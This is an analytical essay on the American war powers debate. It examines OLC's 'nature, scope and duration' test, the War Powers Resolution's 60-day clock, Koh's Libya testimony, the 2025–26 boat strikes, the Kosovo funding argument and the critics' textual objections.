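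Krass identified two interests. One was stability in the Middle East, because a massacre would have driven refugees into Egypt and Tunisia and might have encouraged other rulers to crush protests. The other was the credibility of the Security Council, whose demand for a cease-fire Qadhafi had ignored. She found the two together sufficient and did not decide whether either was enough alone. She also said that the president need not be defending the country from attack, and that American law does not require a Security Council resolution.

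Krass limited "war" to "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. She concluded that the Libya operation fell well short of this because the president had ruled out ground troops (except perhaps for search and rescue), the risk to American forces was low, and allies would soon take over. She compared the plan with 17 days of NATO air strikes in Bosnia in 1995 and about two months of bombing in Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict, both begun without specific approval from Congress.

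The Kosovo campaign was a weak precedent. Dellinger, who had written the Haiti and Bosnia opinions, called it "a very difficult case" in 1999 and criticized the Clinton administration for never publishing its legal reasons. In 2000, OLC concluded that Congress had ratified the campaign after it began, but that does little to establish whether the president could begin it alone.

Krass also drew on Haiti, where Dellinger had defended a ground operation partly because no bombardment would come before it. Krass defended a bombing campaign partly because no ground invasion would follow it. Each distinction makes sense on its own, but together they allow a president to send troops without bombing or to bomb without sending troops. Doing both is then the clearest warning sign of a war.

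### How to apply the test

Administrations of both parties have used the test, as Brookings' *Using Military Force in Iran* notes, and OLC applied it again to the operation against Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. A lawyer following the 2011 version would proceed roughly like this:

1. Check whether Congress has specifically restricted the operation. Krass claimed the president's power "at least insofar as" Congress has not done so.
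2. Name the national interests, and ask whether the president could reasonably find that the operation serves them.
3. Describe the operation as planned, including the risks, and compare it with operations that earlier presidents ordered alone.
4. Ask whether it is likely to become a prolonged and substantial engagement. If so, the president may need Congress's approval first. If not, the president can go ahead.

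Krass wrote that the judgment about war "turns on no single factor". The six below do most of the work in the three opinions.

| Factor | Haiti, 1994 | Bosnia, 1995 | Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | Up to 20,000 | About 20,000 | None, except possibly for rescues |
| Consent of the host state | From the government in exile | From the warring parties | None |
| Expected casualties | Limited risk on either side | Some risk | Low risk for American forces |
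| Risk of escalation | Negligible | Some, but sustained fighting unlikely | Perhaps more than negligible |
| Difficulty of withdrawal | Not a stated reason | High, eased by a plan to leave if peace failed | Low, with no ground force |
| Planned length | Considered, with no fixed limit | While the peace agreement took effect | Short American lead, then handover to allies |
| OLC's conclusion | Not a war | Not a war | Not a war |

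No factor in the table is favorable in all three cases. Ground troops counted against the Bosnia mission, but consent made up for them. The Libya operation lacked consent but used no ground troops. Mixed results like these are to be expected from a test that weighs factors. Such a test lets OLC account for real differences between operations, but it also means that a president who fails on one factor can usually point to another. Whether an engagement is "prolonged" depends partly on its length, yet OLC did not commit to a number of days or months in Bosnia or Libya.

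*War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* finds that the leading considerations in OLC's test are the expected resistance to American forces and the resulting casualties. Dellinger's letter on Haiti counted casualties that American forces might inflict as well as suffer, but the article finds that harm to the other side has rarely mattered much since. The test therefore favors air power, which can kill many people while exposing few Americans to danger. The enemy's strength also matters. OLC can predict a short fight after a strike on a weak state, which has little ability to strike back, but the same strike on China or Russia could start a much larger one.

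Even scholars who accept some version of the test disagree about which uses of force past practice supports. In *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional* (2025), Jack Goldsmith, who once led OLC, quotes the law professor Curtis Bradley as finding support in practice for limited engagements that presidents do not expect to be protracted or to involve "substantial ground troops". Bradley's version fits Libya but is hard to reconcile with sending 20,000 soldiers to Haiti or Bosnia. Goldsmith allows that Bradley may be right, but doubts that Congress's silence has constitutional weight outside a few basic categories of self-defense.

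A separate dispute concerns whether the national interest requirement limits the president. Lederman thinks it does, because he reads it as requiring an interest that has historically supported presidents acting alone. He is wary of "regional stability", which he says had never been the only justification for an operation. On his reading, President Obama's proposed strike on Syria in 2013 would have been unprecedented, because punishing the use of chemical weapons was an important interest but had not supported unilateral force before. The legal scholar Peter Spiro replied that only scale matters and that, beyond immediate threats to Americans, the interest is a "makeweight". Krass's wording is closer to Spiro's position than Lederman's summary suggests, because she asked whether the interests were "sufficiently important", and an interest can be important even if no president has relied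 on it before.

OLC has also hedged on the other half of the test, whether a war in the constitutional sense needs Congress's approval. Krass called such a war a "possible" limit on the president and wrote that it "may" require approval. Dellinger noted in 1995 that earlier administrations had made far broader claims, above all in Korea, and declined to say whether they were right. A later president can therefore still draw on those claims.

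### The 60-day clock as evidence

OLC finds further support for the test in the War Powers Resolution. In his Haiti letter, Dellinger argued that the statute's structure "makes sense only if" presidents may start hostilities without prior approval. In 1999 he argued that the statute does not provide for impeaching a president who sends forces into hostilities without congressional approval, but requires the president to notify Congress and to withdraw in time. Krass inferred from the 60 or 90 days the statute allows that Congress considers its approval most critical for long, major wars like Korea and Vietnam.

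Section 8(d)(2), which the U.S. Code (1994) summarizes in a heading as "construction against grant of Presidential authority", does not defeat the argument made by Dellinger and Krass. Both accepted that the statute grants no power. They used it as evidence of a power the president already had under the Constitution, and a law can recognize a power without granting it.

Section 8(d)(1), on which Scalia had relied in 1975, is a bigger problem for OLC's argument, because its disclaimer protects the authority "of the Congress or of the President". Taylor used it to make a good objection to the Haiti letter. If the statute left the president's power unchanged, it also left Congress's power to declare war unchanged, so the clock cannot have transferred authority over short wars from Congress to the president. In both the Bosnia and Libya opinions, OLC quoted the provision with an ellipsis in place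 of "of the Congress or", leaving only the protection for the president.

Dellinger's "only if" is also too strong. A deadline makes sense even if presidents may act alone only in a few emergencies, because a justified response to an attack can turn into a long war. The Senate evidently saw no contradiction between a deadline and a short list of permitted uses, since its original bill had both. According to *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3, Chapters 10*, a reference work on congressional procedure, the bill allowed force without a declaration of war only in certain circumstances, such as repelling an attack or protecting Americans during an evacuation, and it tied the reporting duty and the termination dates to that list.

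The final statute is more helpful to OLC. Once the Senate gave way on the list, nothing tied the deadline to it, so the deadline also covers hostilities that are not on the list. Congress may have accepted such operations if they were short, or it may just as easily have wanted the deadline to cover every unauthorized operation, including those a president had no right to begin. The text does not settle which, and section 8(d)(1) suggests that Congress deliberately left the question open.

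The inference is stronger for deployments that involve no fighting. These may require a report but do not start the 60-day clock, and Dellinger pointed out in 1995 that section 8(d)(2) does not mention them. Congress plainly assumed that presidents would make such deployments. That assumption supports sending peacekeepers to Bosnia at the parties' invitation, but it gives much weaker support to the air strikes on Libya, which were hostilities in any ordinary sense of the word.

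Relying on the 60-day clock also constrains the president. If the clock is evidence of what Congress accepts, it is evidence only that Congress accepts operations that end within 60 days. A lawyer cannot easily cite the deadline as evidence of the power to begin an operation and then dismiss it as void when it arrives. Lederman accepts this consequence and describes the third way as subject to the statute's time limits. Clinton was less consistent. By Cohen's account, he wrote to the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee in August 1995 to support repealing the withdrawal requirement, less than four months before OLC relied on it in the Bosnia opinion.

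### A test of what the president expects

The test depends entirely on what the president anticipates. This is reasonable because lawyers must decide whether an operation needs Congress's advance approval before anyone knows how it will go. It would make little sense to call a limited mission unlawful from its first day because the enemy fought harder than anyone could reasonably have expected.

But the forecast comes mainly from the president, who wants to act. On March 21, 2011, two days after OLC's advice had cleared the way for the strikes, Obama reported to Congress that they would be "limited in their nature, duration, and scope". The phrase closely follows OLC's test, and in her written opinion Krass then quoted the report as evidence that the operation met that test. The plan was limited in important ways, and OLC has no intelligence service of its own to check such predictions, but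 a president who knows the test also knows what wording the lawyers need.

Forecasts can also go out of date. Krass noted that the military operation in Libya did not aim to remove Qadhafi, and that allies had taken over responsibility for it by March 31. The NATO campaign continued with American support until the end of October, after rebels had overthrown and killed Qadhafi. American forces suffered few losses and fought no ground war, so OLC might well have reached the same conclusion with hindsight. But neither Dellinger's Bosnia opinion nor Krass's Libya opinion described any duty to reassess if an operation grew longer or took on new aims.

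The 60-day clock is therefore the main legal check when a forecast proves wrong, because it depends on what actually happens. Dellinger seemed to rely on it as such a check. He told the 1999 panel that no president had kept forces in unauthorized hostilities past the deadline until, possibly, Kosovo. In April 2011, Chesney noticed that Krass had not addressed whether operations in Libya would have to stop when the time ran out. By June the administration had to address that question, and it argued that the continuing American operations were not the kind of "hostilities" the deadline covers.

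## The view that limited force falls outside the statute

The Obama administration did not challenge the deadline when American operations in Libya passed 60 days in May 2011. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, quoted the 1980 passage in which Harmon accepted the 60-day limit and asked whether the executive still held that view. Harold Koh, the State Department's Legal Adviser, replied in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (2011) that it did.

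Lawyers who take Koh's approach accept the statute but argue that it does not apply to a particular operation. They have argued that limited force is not "hostilities", that troops who respond to an attack have not been "introduced" into hostilities, and that Congress authorized an operation by funding it.

### Koh's four limits on Libya

Obama adopted the first of these arguments over OLC's objection and explained it to Congress on June 15. Koh defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28, in testimony titled *Libya and War Powers* (2011).

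He started from the fact that Congress had left "hostilities" undefined. When a House member suggested in 1973 that the word was open to different interpretations, Senator Jacob Javits, one of the bill's main sponsors, agreed, and said "that decision would be for the President to make". Koh then cited a line of executive statements. The State Department's 1975 definition required active exchanges of fire. Harmon wrote in 1980 that the statute was mainly concerned with "full military engagements". In 1993 a State Department official told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not require withdrawal. From these statements Koh drew four limits that, taken together, kept the Libya operation outside the deadline:

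- *Mission.* Since April 4, American forces had played a supporting role in a NATO operation to protect civilians, under a Security Council resolution.
- *Exposure.* No Americans had died, none were on the ground, and none were in active exchanges of fire.
- *Escalation.* There was little chance that the operation would grow into a war with a large American ground force or heavy casualties.
- *Means.* The violence that American forces inflicted or made possible was modest in frequency, intensity and severity.

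American aircraft were still attacking Libya, however. By Koh's account, the United States mostly supplied intelligence and refueling, and its allies flew the overwhelming majority of strike missions. But American forces also struck Libyan air defenses, and Predator drones fired on other targets. Koh called the munitions dropped since the handover to NATO a "tiny fraction" of those used in Kosovo in 1999, when American forces delivered more than 23,000 weapons in 78 days. The comparison shows that Libya was a much smaller campaign but leaves open whether it was too small for the statute to cover.

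Lugar also asked about the refueling. He wanted to know whether the administration would say that people who gave the Taliban the same kind of help were taking a direct part in hostilities against the United States. Koh answered that direct participation in hostilities was a concept from the law of war, that its limits were disputed, and that lawyers had not generally used it to interpret the War Powers Resolution.

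When Lugar asked about "armed conflict", Koh again distinguished between bodies of law. He agreed that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya under international law, but denied that they were in hostilities under the statute. This is awkward because the House committee had chosen "hostilities" as the broader term. Koh acknowledged that choice in a footnote, but wrote that the committee's report gave "no clear direction" on what either term meant. Yet the report's next sentence extended hostilities to confrontations without any shooting.

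In *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR* (2011), Chesney thought Koh struggled with this objection but had arguably defeated another, which rests on section 8(c). That section treats assigning American troops to accompany or coordinate foreign forces in combat as an "introduction" of American forces. Koh argued that such an assignment triggers only a report, since otherwise lending one adviser to an ally could start the 60-day clock.

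Koh's precedents support his reading less than he suggested. He noted that earlier presidents had denied or declined to acknowledge hostilities in Lebanon and Grenada in 1983 and in Somalia in 1993. These cases show that the narrow reading predates Libya. But Americans came under fire in all three, so the cases do not fit the 1975 definition that Koh also relied on. A reading that excludes Grenada, where about 1,900 troops landed and nearly 20 Americans died, would also exclude most of what presidents do without Congress. In the Lebanon case, Congress rejected the president's reading. Executive Functions points out that the 1983 law authorizing the Marines' mission also declared that the statute's clock had started.

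Members of Congress took conflicting positions on Libya. Koh quoted leaders of both parties who thought the administration was within the law, including House Speaker John Boehner on June 1. But Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* recounts that Boehner also wrote to Obama, saying the president would be in violation of the resolution unless he obtained authorization or withdrew. The Foreign Relations Committee, before which Koh testified, approved bipartisan language declaring that the operations since April 4 were hostilities and could continue only under section 5(b), but the language did not become law.

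Timing is another problem for Koh's case, which was strongest for the period after April 4, when the American role had shrunk. Section 5(b) requires the president to end "any use" of the forces covered by the original report, and does not provide that lighter fighting is enough. If the opening strikes in March were hostilities, Koh also needed to explain why a smaller role stopped a clock that had already started.

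The argument's most serious drawback is that it weakens the clock as a check on the president. Koh wrote that the limits that kept Libya from being a "war" also "inform our analysis of the War Powers Resolution". *The War Powers Resolution and the Counter-Houthi Mission* (Goldsmith and Gluck, 2024) describes this as reading OLC's constitutional standard into the word "hostilities", and warns that it would remove the statute's limits from much "light-footprint warfare", in which Americans fight from a distance and face little danger. If the same facts decide whether a president may start an operation alone and whether the clock applies to it, the clock will not apply to most operations that a president may start alone.

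The best defense of Koh's argument is that it was narrow. He said he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four limits had been absent or had differed in degree. He also asked the Senate to authorize the operation and promised the administration would keep watching for changes in its role. On those terms, few later operations would match Libya.

### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

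The Trump administration used a much simpler version of this argument. On September 2, 2025, American forces began attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs through the Caribbean and, later, the eastern Pacific. Trump reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, so the deadline was November 3. According to Just Security, 15 strikes had killed 65 people by November 2.

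Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval. The Washington Post first reported this in a story that the Daily Herald also ran, as *Trump administration tells Congress war law doesn’t apply to cartel strikes*. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Examiner, in *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, that even at its broadest the statute applies to placing American service members "in harm's way". The official said the strikes did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'" because they came largely from drones launched from ships too far away for the crews of the targeted boats to threaten.

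The strikes continued long after the deadline. The death toll had reached 205 by the end of May 2026, according to ABC News' *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 3* (2026). Three weeks later, ABC News reported another attack in *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). Ceder and Sullivan (2025) were still updating their timeline, *A list of US military strikes against alleged drug-carrying vessels*, in late August 2026.

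The administration's argument has some basis in earlier executive positions. The 1975 definition refers to *exchanges* of fire, and there is no exchange when a crew cannot shoot back. Koh had argued that the Congress of 1973 was "principally concerned with the safety of U.S. forces", citing the statute's text, which ties the deadline to the introduction of American forces into hostilities and so seems to focus on the dangers they face.

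But exposure was only one of Koh's four limits, and the boat strikes clearly did not meet at least one of the others. American forces were carrying out the campaign themselves, without NATO command or a Security Council resolution. The risk of escalation was also harder to dismiss, since the administration was also preparing for possible action against Venezuela. Koh had denied advocating a theory "indifferent to the loss of non-American lives", but the senior official gave no weight in the explanation to how many people the strikes killed.

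Brian Finucane, the former State Department lawyer who wrote the Just Security article, objects on historical grounds. In 1973 Nixon was bombing Cambodia without authorization. Representative Clement Zablocki, one of the statute's main authors, said that the executive's arrogance in insisting on that bombing was what "really helped" the bill. Since an air campaign helped provoke Congress to pass the statute, Congress probably did not mean to exempt air campaigns from it. The example does not fully settle the question of drones, though, because American crews had to fly over Cambodia.

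Executive practice is a closer match. Clinton reported the cruise missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama reported strikes on radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump reported strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. Finucane counts all of these as reports of hostilities. That is partly an inference, since presidents rarely name the subsection they are reporting under. The inference is sound for missiles fired from ships at sea, because such strikes send no combat-equipped troops into a foreign country and it is hard to see what besides hostilities would require a report. Trump's report of September 4 fits the same pattern.

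The administration also claimed to be in an armed conflict with the traffickers, so it has the same difficulty with the House report that Koh had. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL points out this contradiction in *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026). It also argues that the Constitution's framers left presidents a limited power of defense and made no exception for whole classes of attack in which few Americans were likely to get hurt.

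### What the exposure argument means for remote weapons

If danger to Americans decides whether there are hostilities, the military can avoid the statute by attacking from farther away or using uncrewed aircraft. Finucane concludes that the boat-strike reading exempts "a broad swath of common U.S. military action". Nothing in the official's explanation depended on how long the campaign lasted, so a president could run a drone campaign for years against people who cannot reach American forces without ever starting the clock. Koh's version would stop such a campaign at some point, because he also counted the severity of the violence, but he did not name a threshold.

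Drone strikes on al-Qaeda do not depend on the exposure argument. Lugar raised with Koh a suspicion that the administration was avoiding the word "hostilities" in Libya to keep its freedom to use drones in places like Somalia. Koh replied that Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001, including drone strikes, and that this authorization satisfied the War Powers Resolution. The exposure argument matters for remote strikes on other targets, for which the president has no statutory authorization.

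This view could also weaken Congress's ability to respond. The fast-track procedures that let members force a vote on withdrawal depend on the word "hostilities". Finucane expects that the executive may call a resolution defective if it orders forces out of "hostilities" that do not exist under the executive's reading. The reporting duty that Congress added in 2023 is less vulnerable, because a one-sided drone strike is an "attack" even if it is not an exchange of fire.

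The exposure argument is strongest when the opponent is weak. Goldsmith and Gluck thought the Biden administration would find it hard to use in Yemen, where the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of the north, were firing missiles and drones at American ships. The threat of escalation was also much greater there than in Libya. Executive lawyers have relied on another word in the statute when the enemy returns fire.

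### Forces that answer an attack

That word is "introduced", which Harmon had taken in 1980 to imply a decision to put forces into hostilities. Koh noticed that section 5(c) instead covers forces "engaged in hostilities". According to Anderson, later administrations have suggested a general rule that forces have not been introduced into hostilities if they come under attack during an otherwise lawful mission and respond in reasonable self-defense. On this view no clock starts, and administrations took this position on the escort of tankers in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, and again on the Houthis.

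The basic idea behind the rule is sensible. Suppose someone fires on an American destroyer on an ordinary patrol and the destroyer fires back. If that exchange triggered the statute's time limit, an attacker could set a deadline for the ship's withdrawal by shooting at it, and the president would need a vote of Congress to continue the patrol past that date. Congress probably did not want to give foreign enemies that power.

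The dispute is about how far the rule applies when fighting continues. On October 19, 2023, American warships began shooting down drones and missiles launched from Yemen over the Red Sea. Crisis Group describes several of these actions as apparent "unit self-defense", although it was not always clear what the missiles and drones were aimed at. On January 11, 2024, American and British forces attacked Houthi targets in Yemen itself. The United States carried out eight more rounds of attacks in the next two weeks, and President Biden said they would continue. The administration presented the campaign as defensive action and not as hostilities, according to iNFOnews' *Middle East conflicts revive clash between the president and Congress*.

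The self-defense reading fits shooting down an incoming missile much better than bombing targets on land, where the president chose the targets and the time. Goldsmith and Gluck thought it would be hard to argue, after the January strikes, that American troops had not been introduced into hostilities. They gave more credit to a constitutional version of the argument, that Congress cannot make a president stop protecting troops who are under attack, but warned that it would amount to "a sweeping circumvention" of the statute. A president can station forces around the world without asking Congress, often within range of people who want to attack them. If every response to such an attack is exempt, a president can get into a long war by placing troops in danger and waiting for an attack.

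Reporting also suffers. In *U.S. Strikes on Houthi Targets in Yemen Raise War Powers Issues*, the Congressional Research Service found that Biden's notifications covered only a fraction of the related American operations, and added that his stated justifications arguably contradicted the statute.

Another reply is that the clock also covers forces introduced into imminent hostilities. A patrol in quiet waters does not meet that description, but warships sent to escort merchant vessels through waters where people are already shooting do, because combat is likely, whoever fires first. The tanker escorts of the 1980s are an example. They began after an Iraqi attack, described as accidental, killed 37 sailors on an American ship, and they led to repeated combat with Iran.

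The Trump administration prepared the same argument in May 2026 for Project Freedom, an operation with 15,000 service members to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised "no shooting unless we're shot at first". Iranian forces reportedly attacked the Americans more than ten times in two days. The claim of self-defense was weaker than it had been in the Red Sea, because the United States had started the war with Iran two months before. The administration therefore also needed to treat the operation as separate from that war.

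A lawyer who accepts both this reading and the exposure argument can exempt many operations from the statute. Strikes on people who cannot shoot back would not be hostilities, and fighting people who shoot first would not count as introducing forces into hostilities. The statute would then mainly cover operations in which the president chooses to attack an enemy able to do serious harm in return.

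### Paying for the war in Kosovo

Even if the War Powers Resolution's clock is running, Congress can stop it by authorizing the operation. The Clinton administration claimed that Congress had done this for the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia by paying for it. Under section 8(a)(1), however, a spending law counts as authorization only if it expressly states that it does, and the Kosovo spending law did not mention the War Powers Resolution. The Senate had wanted this requirement because a federal appeals court had treated defense spending and an extension of the draft as approval of the Vietnam War.

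The bombing began on March 24, and the 60 days ran out on May 25. On April 28 the House refused to order the forces out or to declare war. It voted 249 to 180 to block money for ground troops unless Congress specifically authorized them, and it tied 213 to 213 on a resolution authorizing the air campaign. In May, Congress passed an emergency spending bill with more than $5 billion for Kosovo, by 269 to 158 in the House and 64 to 36 in the Senate. Clinton signed it four days before the deadline.

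OLC advised that month that the spending law authorized the campaign to continue, and published its reasons in *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000). Randolph Moss, who then led OLC, relied on the general rule that Congress can approve executive action by funding it, and on the old principle that one Congress cannot bind a later one. He argued that section 8(a)(1) would be unconstitutional if it prevented a later Congress from authorizing a war without using certain "magical passwords". He therefore read the section as a "background principle", under which the lack of the statement it requires counts against authorization if a spending law is ambiguous. On his reading, Congress's clear intent to authorize the fighting still prevails and partly repeals section 8(a)(1) by implication.

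Moss had good authority for this. In 1908 the Supreme Court considered an earlier law that preserved old criminal penalties unless a repealing law "expressly" ended them, and said that even such a rule must give way to the clear will of a later Congress. OLC had taken much the same view of section 8(a)(1) in November 1973, within weeks of the override, so the position did not originate with Moss. Goldsmith calls the basic reasoning plausible in his Executive Functions essay *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War*.

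It is less certain that Congress had shown a clear intent. Moss's best evidence was the law's requirement that Clinton report within 30 days on the current campaign and on deployments planned through September, which made sense only if the campaign could outlast May 25. Defense Secretary William Cohen had told Congress that the money would sustain the air war through the end of the fiscal year. Opponents understood this too. Representative Pete Stark warned that the money would give Clinton "the authorization needed under the War Powers Act".

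Other evidence suggested that Congress had not meant to authorize the air war by funding it. The House had failed to pass an explicit authorization on a tie vote. The tie shows that members who would fund the campaign were not necessarily willing to authorize it, although Moss dismissed the April votes as ambiguous. Representative Porter Goss said during the debate that it was "not about policy" but "about money". Congress had included the required statement in the law authorizing the 1991 Gulf War, and section 8(a)(1) left it free to do the same in 1999 or to repeal the section.

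Two federal judges expressed doubts that the spending law authorized the air war when 31 members of Congress sued Clinton. The courts dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, so neither judge's view was a ruling. Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the law was not an authorization within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution. Judge Raymond Randolph pointed out that members may fund a war they oppose because they do not want to endanger soldiers already in the field. Moss answered that the United States had no ground troops in combat in that war, and that aircrews were in danger only while they flew. He added that Congress could have phased out the money or restricted its use, but had instead made it available until spent. This is a good answer to Randolph, but it does not explain why members who declined to authorize the air war on April 28 should count as having authorized it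 three weeks later.

Moss's strongest point may be that the clock exists to make Congress consider a war and decide whether it should continue, and in 1999 Congress debated Kosovo repeatedly before it voted to fund the operation. But under his reading, a member who wants to fund forces in the field while reserving judgment on the war, as section 8(a)(1) allows, has to worry that a lawyer will later treat the vote as consent.

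The same worry arose over Iran in March 2026, when Finucane warned in Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026) that sufficiently specific funding could legalize a war Congress had never approved. The administration later requested $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for defense, according to CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026). The White House budget director put the cost of the Iran war at about $30 billion, which left much of the request for other purposes. A law that funded the war along with other things would be weaker evidence that Congress meant to authorize the war than a law that funded only the war.

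Senator Angus King, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *For Trump, Emergency Cash from Congress Means Approval for More War*, refused to support the funding because it "implicitly is an authorization". Such warnings can backfire, since Moss had used opponents' warnings about Kosovo as proof that Congress knew what it was approving. Katherine Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted in Talking Points Memo's *The One Real Lever Congress Has to Stop Trump’s Iran War* that no Supreme Court decision settles whether spending can replace authorization. Goldsmith suggests Congress could pay for the operations and state in the same law that the money is not an authorization. The president could then spend the money but not cite it as a reason to ignore the 60-day clock.

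## The critics' view that the text binds

The critics start from the text of the Constitution and the 1973 statute, while executive lawyers rely on what earlier presidents did and earlier lawyers wrote. The critics regard much of the later practice as violations of that text. They come from both political camps. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the former government lawyers Brian Finucane and Tess Bridgeman make much the same case as libertarians at the Cato Institute and Bryce Poole of Advancing American Freedom, a conservative group. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Poole writes that the 60-day limit has not forced any president to withdraw in more than five decades, and calls Trump "no anomaly".

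### Who decides on war

The critics first argue that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war. They read the change from "make" war to "declare" war as leaving presidents only the power to repel sudden attacks, and the recorded debate largely supports them. Roger Sherman said the president should be able "to repel and not to commence war". Only one delegate, Pierce Butler, wanted the president to hold the war power. Fisher (2019), in *Congress Must Protect Its Constitutional Power Over War*, adds that James Wilson assured Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that no "single man" could involve the country in war.

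Several early leaders described their own powers in the same way. *War Powers* (1973), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the Senate's version of the bill, collects examples. In 1812 President Madison listed Britain's attacks on American shipping and left it to Congress to decide whether to fight. When Colombia asked in 1824 how the United States would resist European intervention in Latin America, Secretary of State John Quincy Adams replied that the decision belonged to the legislature. President Buchanan told Congress in 1858 that without its direct authority he could not use force "except in resisting and repelling hostile attacks".

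These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that presidents always believed they had a general power to start small wars. But the committee acknowledged that nineteenth-century presidents used force on their own authority against pirates and slave traders, to chase criminals across borders, and to protect Americans where local government had broken down. It wrote that custom gave such actions "a certain informal sanction". It distinguished them from large operations against other states, which it believed no president before the twentieth century had claimed the right to order alone.

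### What the 1973 committees wanted

In the second step of their argument, critics read "hostilities" in the statute as broadly as the House committee did, and give little weight to the State Department's narrower 1975 definition. Two of these critics, Finucane and Bridgeman, concede in Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) that Congress would have been "on much stronger footing" if it had put the committee's explanation into the statute as a definition.

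The Senate report supports a broad reading less directly. The committee complained that Nixon was still bombing Cambodia after American troops had left Indochina, when he could no longer say he was protecting them. This complaint supports Finucane's point that Congress had air campaigns in mind.

The committee also heard from former officials who had exercised the powers it wanted to limit. Nicholas Katzenbach had told senators in 1967 that the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which President Johnson used to justify the Vietnam War, was as broad as any declaration of war. In 1973 he testified that the Senate bill was constitutional and would bind the president. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, did not think such a law would have sharply affected the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but Nixon took the opposite view of the final bill in his veto message six months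 later.

The Senate report is good evidence of why Congress acted, but weaker evidence of what the enacted sections require, because the final law left out the Senate bill's binding list. The House report is better evidence of what "hostilities" means, because the final law kept that word.

### Why the statute grants no free 60 days

Defenders of the Iran war often said that the statute lets a president fight for 60 days without congressional approval. Critics have given two answers, one much better than the other.

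The Washington Examiner's *No, the War Powers Resolution doesn't give the president 60 days* relies on section 2(c), under which presidents may send forces into hostilities "only" with Congress's approval or after an attack. The article concludes that the 60 days are available only to a president who is repelling an attack. This simple argument requires section 2(c) to be a binding rule. But according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents*, the conference report that Harmon cited suggests that the section's list of circumstances is not even complete. The Examiner's reading also has the odd result that a president who started an illegal war would have no deadline, because the deadline would apply only to defensive operations.

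The other answer does not depend on section 2(c). Section 4(a) requires a report "in any case" in which a president sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war, whether or not the president had the right to send them. The 60-day limit therefore applies to lawful and unlawful operations alike. A deadline for stopping does not make the earlier conduct lawful, and section 8(d) rules out reading the deadline as a grant of power. Bridgeman and Hathaway take this view in Just Security's *At the 60-Day Mark, the Iran War is Triply Illegal* (2026), where they count fighting past the deadline as a further violation in a war that was already unlawful.

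This second answer shows that the statute does not give presidents the power to fight for 60 days, but it does not refute OLC's claim that the Constitution gives them that power for operations short of "war".

Critics disagree about what the statute allows during its 60-day period. Louis Fisher, who spent four decades advising Congress on the separation of powers, thinks it allows military action without approval, and faults Congress for that. *Trump Had 60 Days To End the Iran War* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also treats the statute as writing into law a president's ability to send troops into hostilities. At Cato, Molly Nixon and Katherine Thompson describe the period as "defensive latitude". Senator John Curtis, a Republican, takes a similar position in Deseret News (2026), calling the law a reasonable compromise that gives presidents time for emergency measures and then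 leaves the decision to Congress. Fisher's reading fits the way presidents have used the law but is hard to reconcile with section 8(d). The defensive reading fits the sponsors' aims better than it fits the text, which does not limit the 60 days to defense.

### The objection to practice as a source of power

Finally, the critics attack the argument from precedent. In 1973 the Senate committee quoted the legal historian Raoul Berger: "Illegality is not legitimated by repetition." They argue that past uses of force by presidents are evidence of legal power only if Congress or a court had a real chance to stop the president and chose not to because it thought he was right.

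Critics also argue that most of the listed precedents are too minor to justify a war like Korea, in which tens of thousands of Americans died. When President Truman sent forces there in 1950, Senator Scott Lucas defended him by pointing to more than 100 earlier occasions on which presidents had risked war without consulting Congress. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin replied that most of them involved fighting pirates or chasing bandits and cattle rustlers over the Mexican border.

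The Senate committee thought such precedents had "a spurious self-legitimizing effect", because each new president assumes that the office includes every power the last one exercised, properly or not. The committee also blamed Congress for its "passive acquiescence". More than fifty years later, Ruhl (2026) similarly concludes in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that silence from Congress and the courts has let presidents take over the power to declare war.

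Dudziak also warns that lawyers who use practice to interpret the Constitution can set that practice above a statute, since the Constitution outranks any law Congress passes. Presidents could then gain a power by using it, and Congress could not take it back by legislating. The danger is real but avoidable. Harmon relied heavily on practice in 1980 and still accepted the 60-day limit.

### The case for relying on practice

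Supreme Court opinions partly support the defenders of practice, although the president lost both of the cases described here. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which blocked Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a "systematic, unbroken" executive practice could shape the meaning of executive power if Congress had long known of it and never questioned it. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), on appointments made while the Senate was in recess, the Court gave great weight to practice, noting that the Senate as a body had not challenged the president's reading for at least three-quarters of a century.

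The critics' best historical source also relies on practice. The Senate committee wanted to let presidents rescue Americans abroad, and it justified this partly by "subsequent historical practice". A critic who accepts that reasoning cannot reject all arguments from practice, and has to explain why practice supports rescues but not air strikes.

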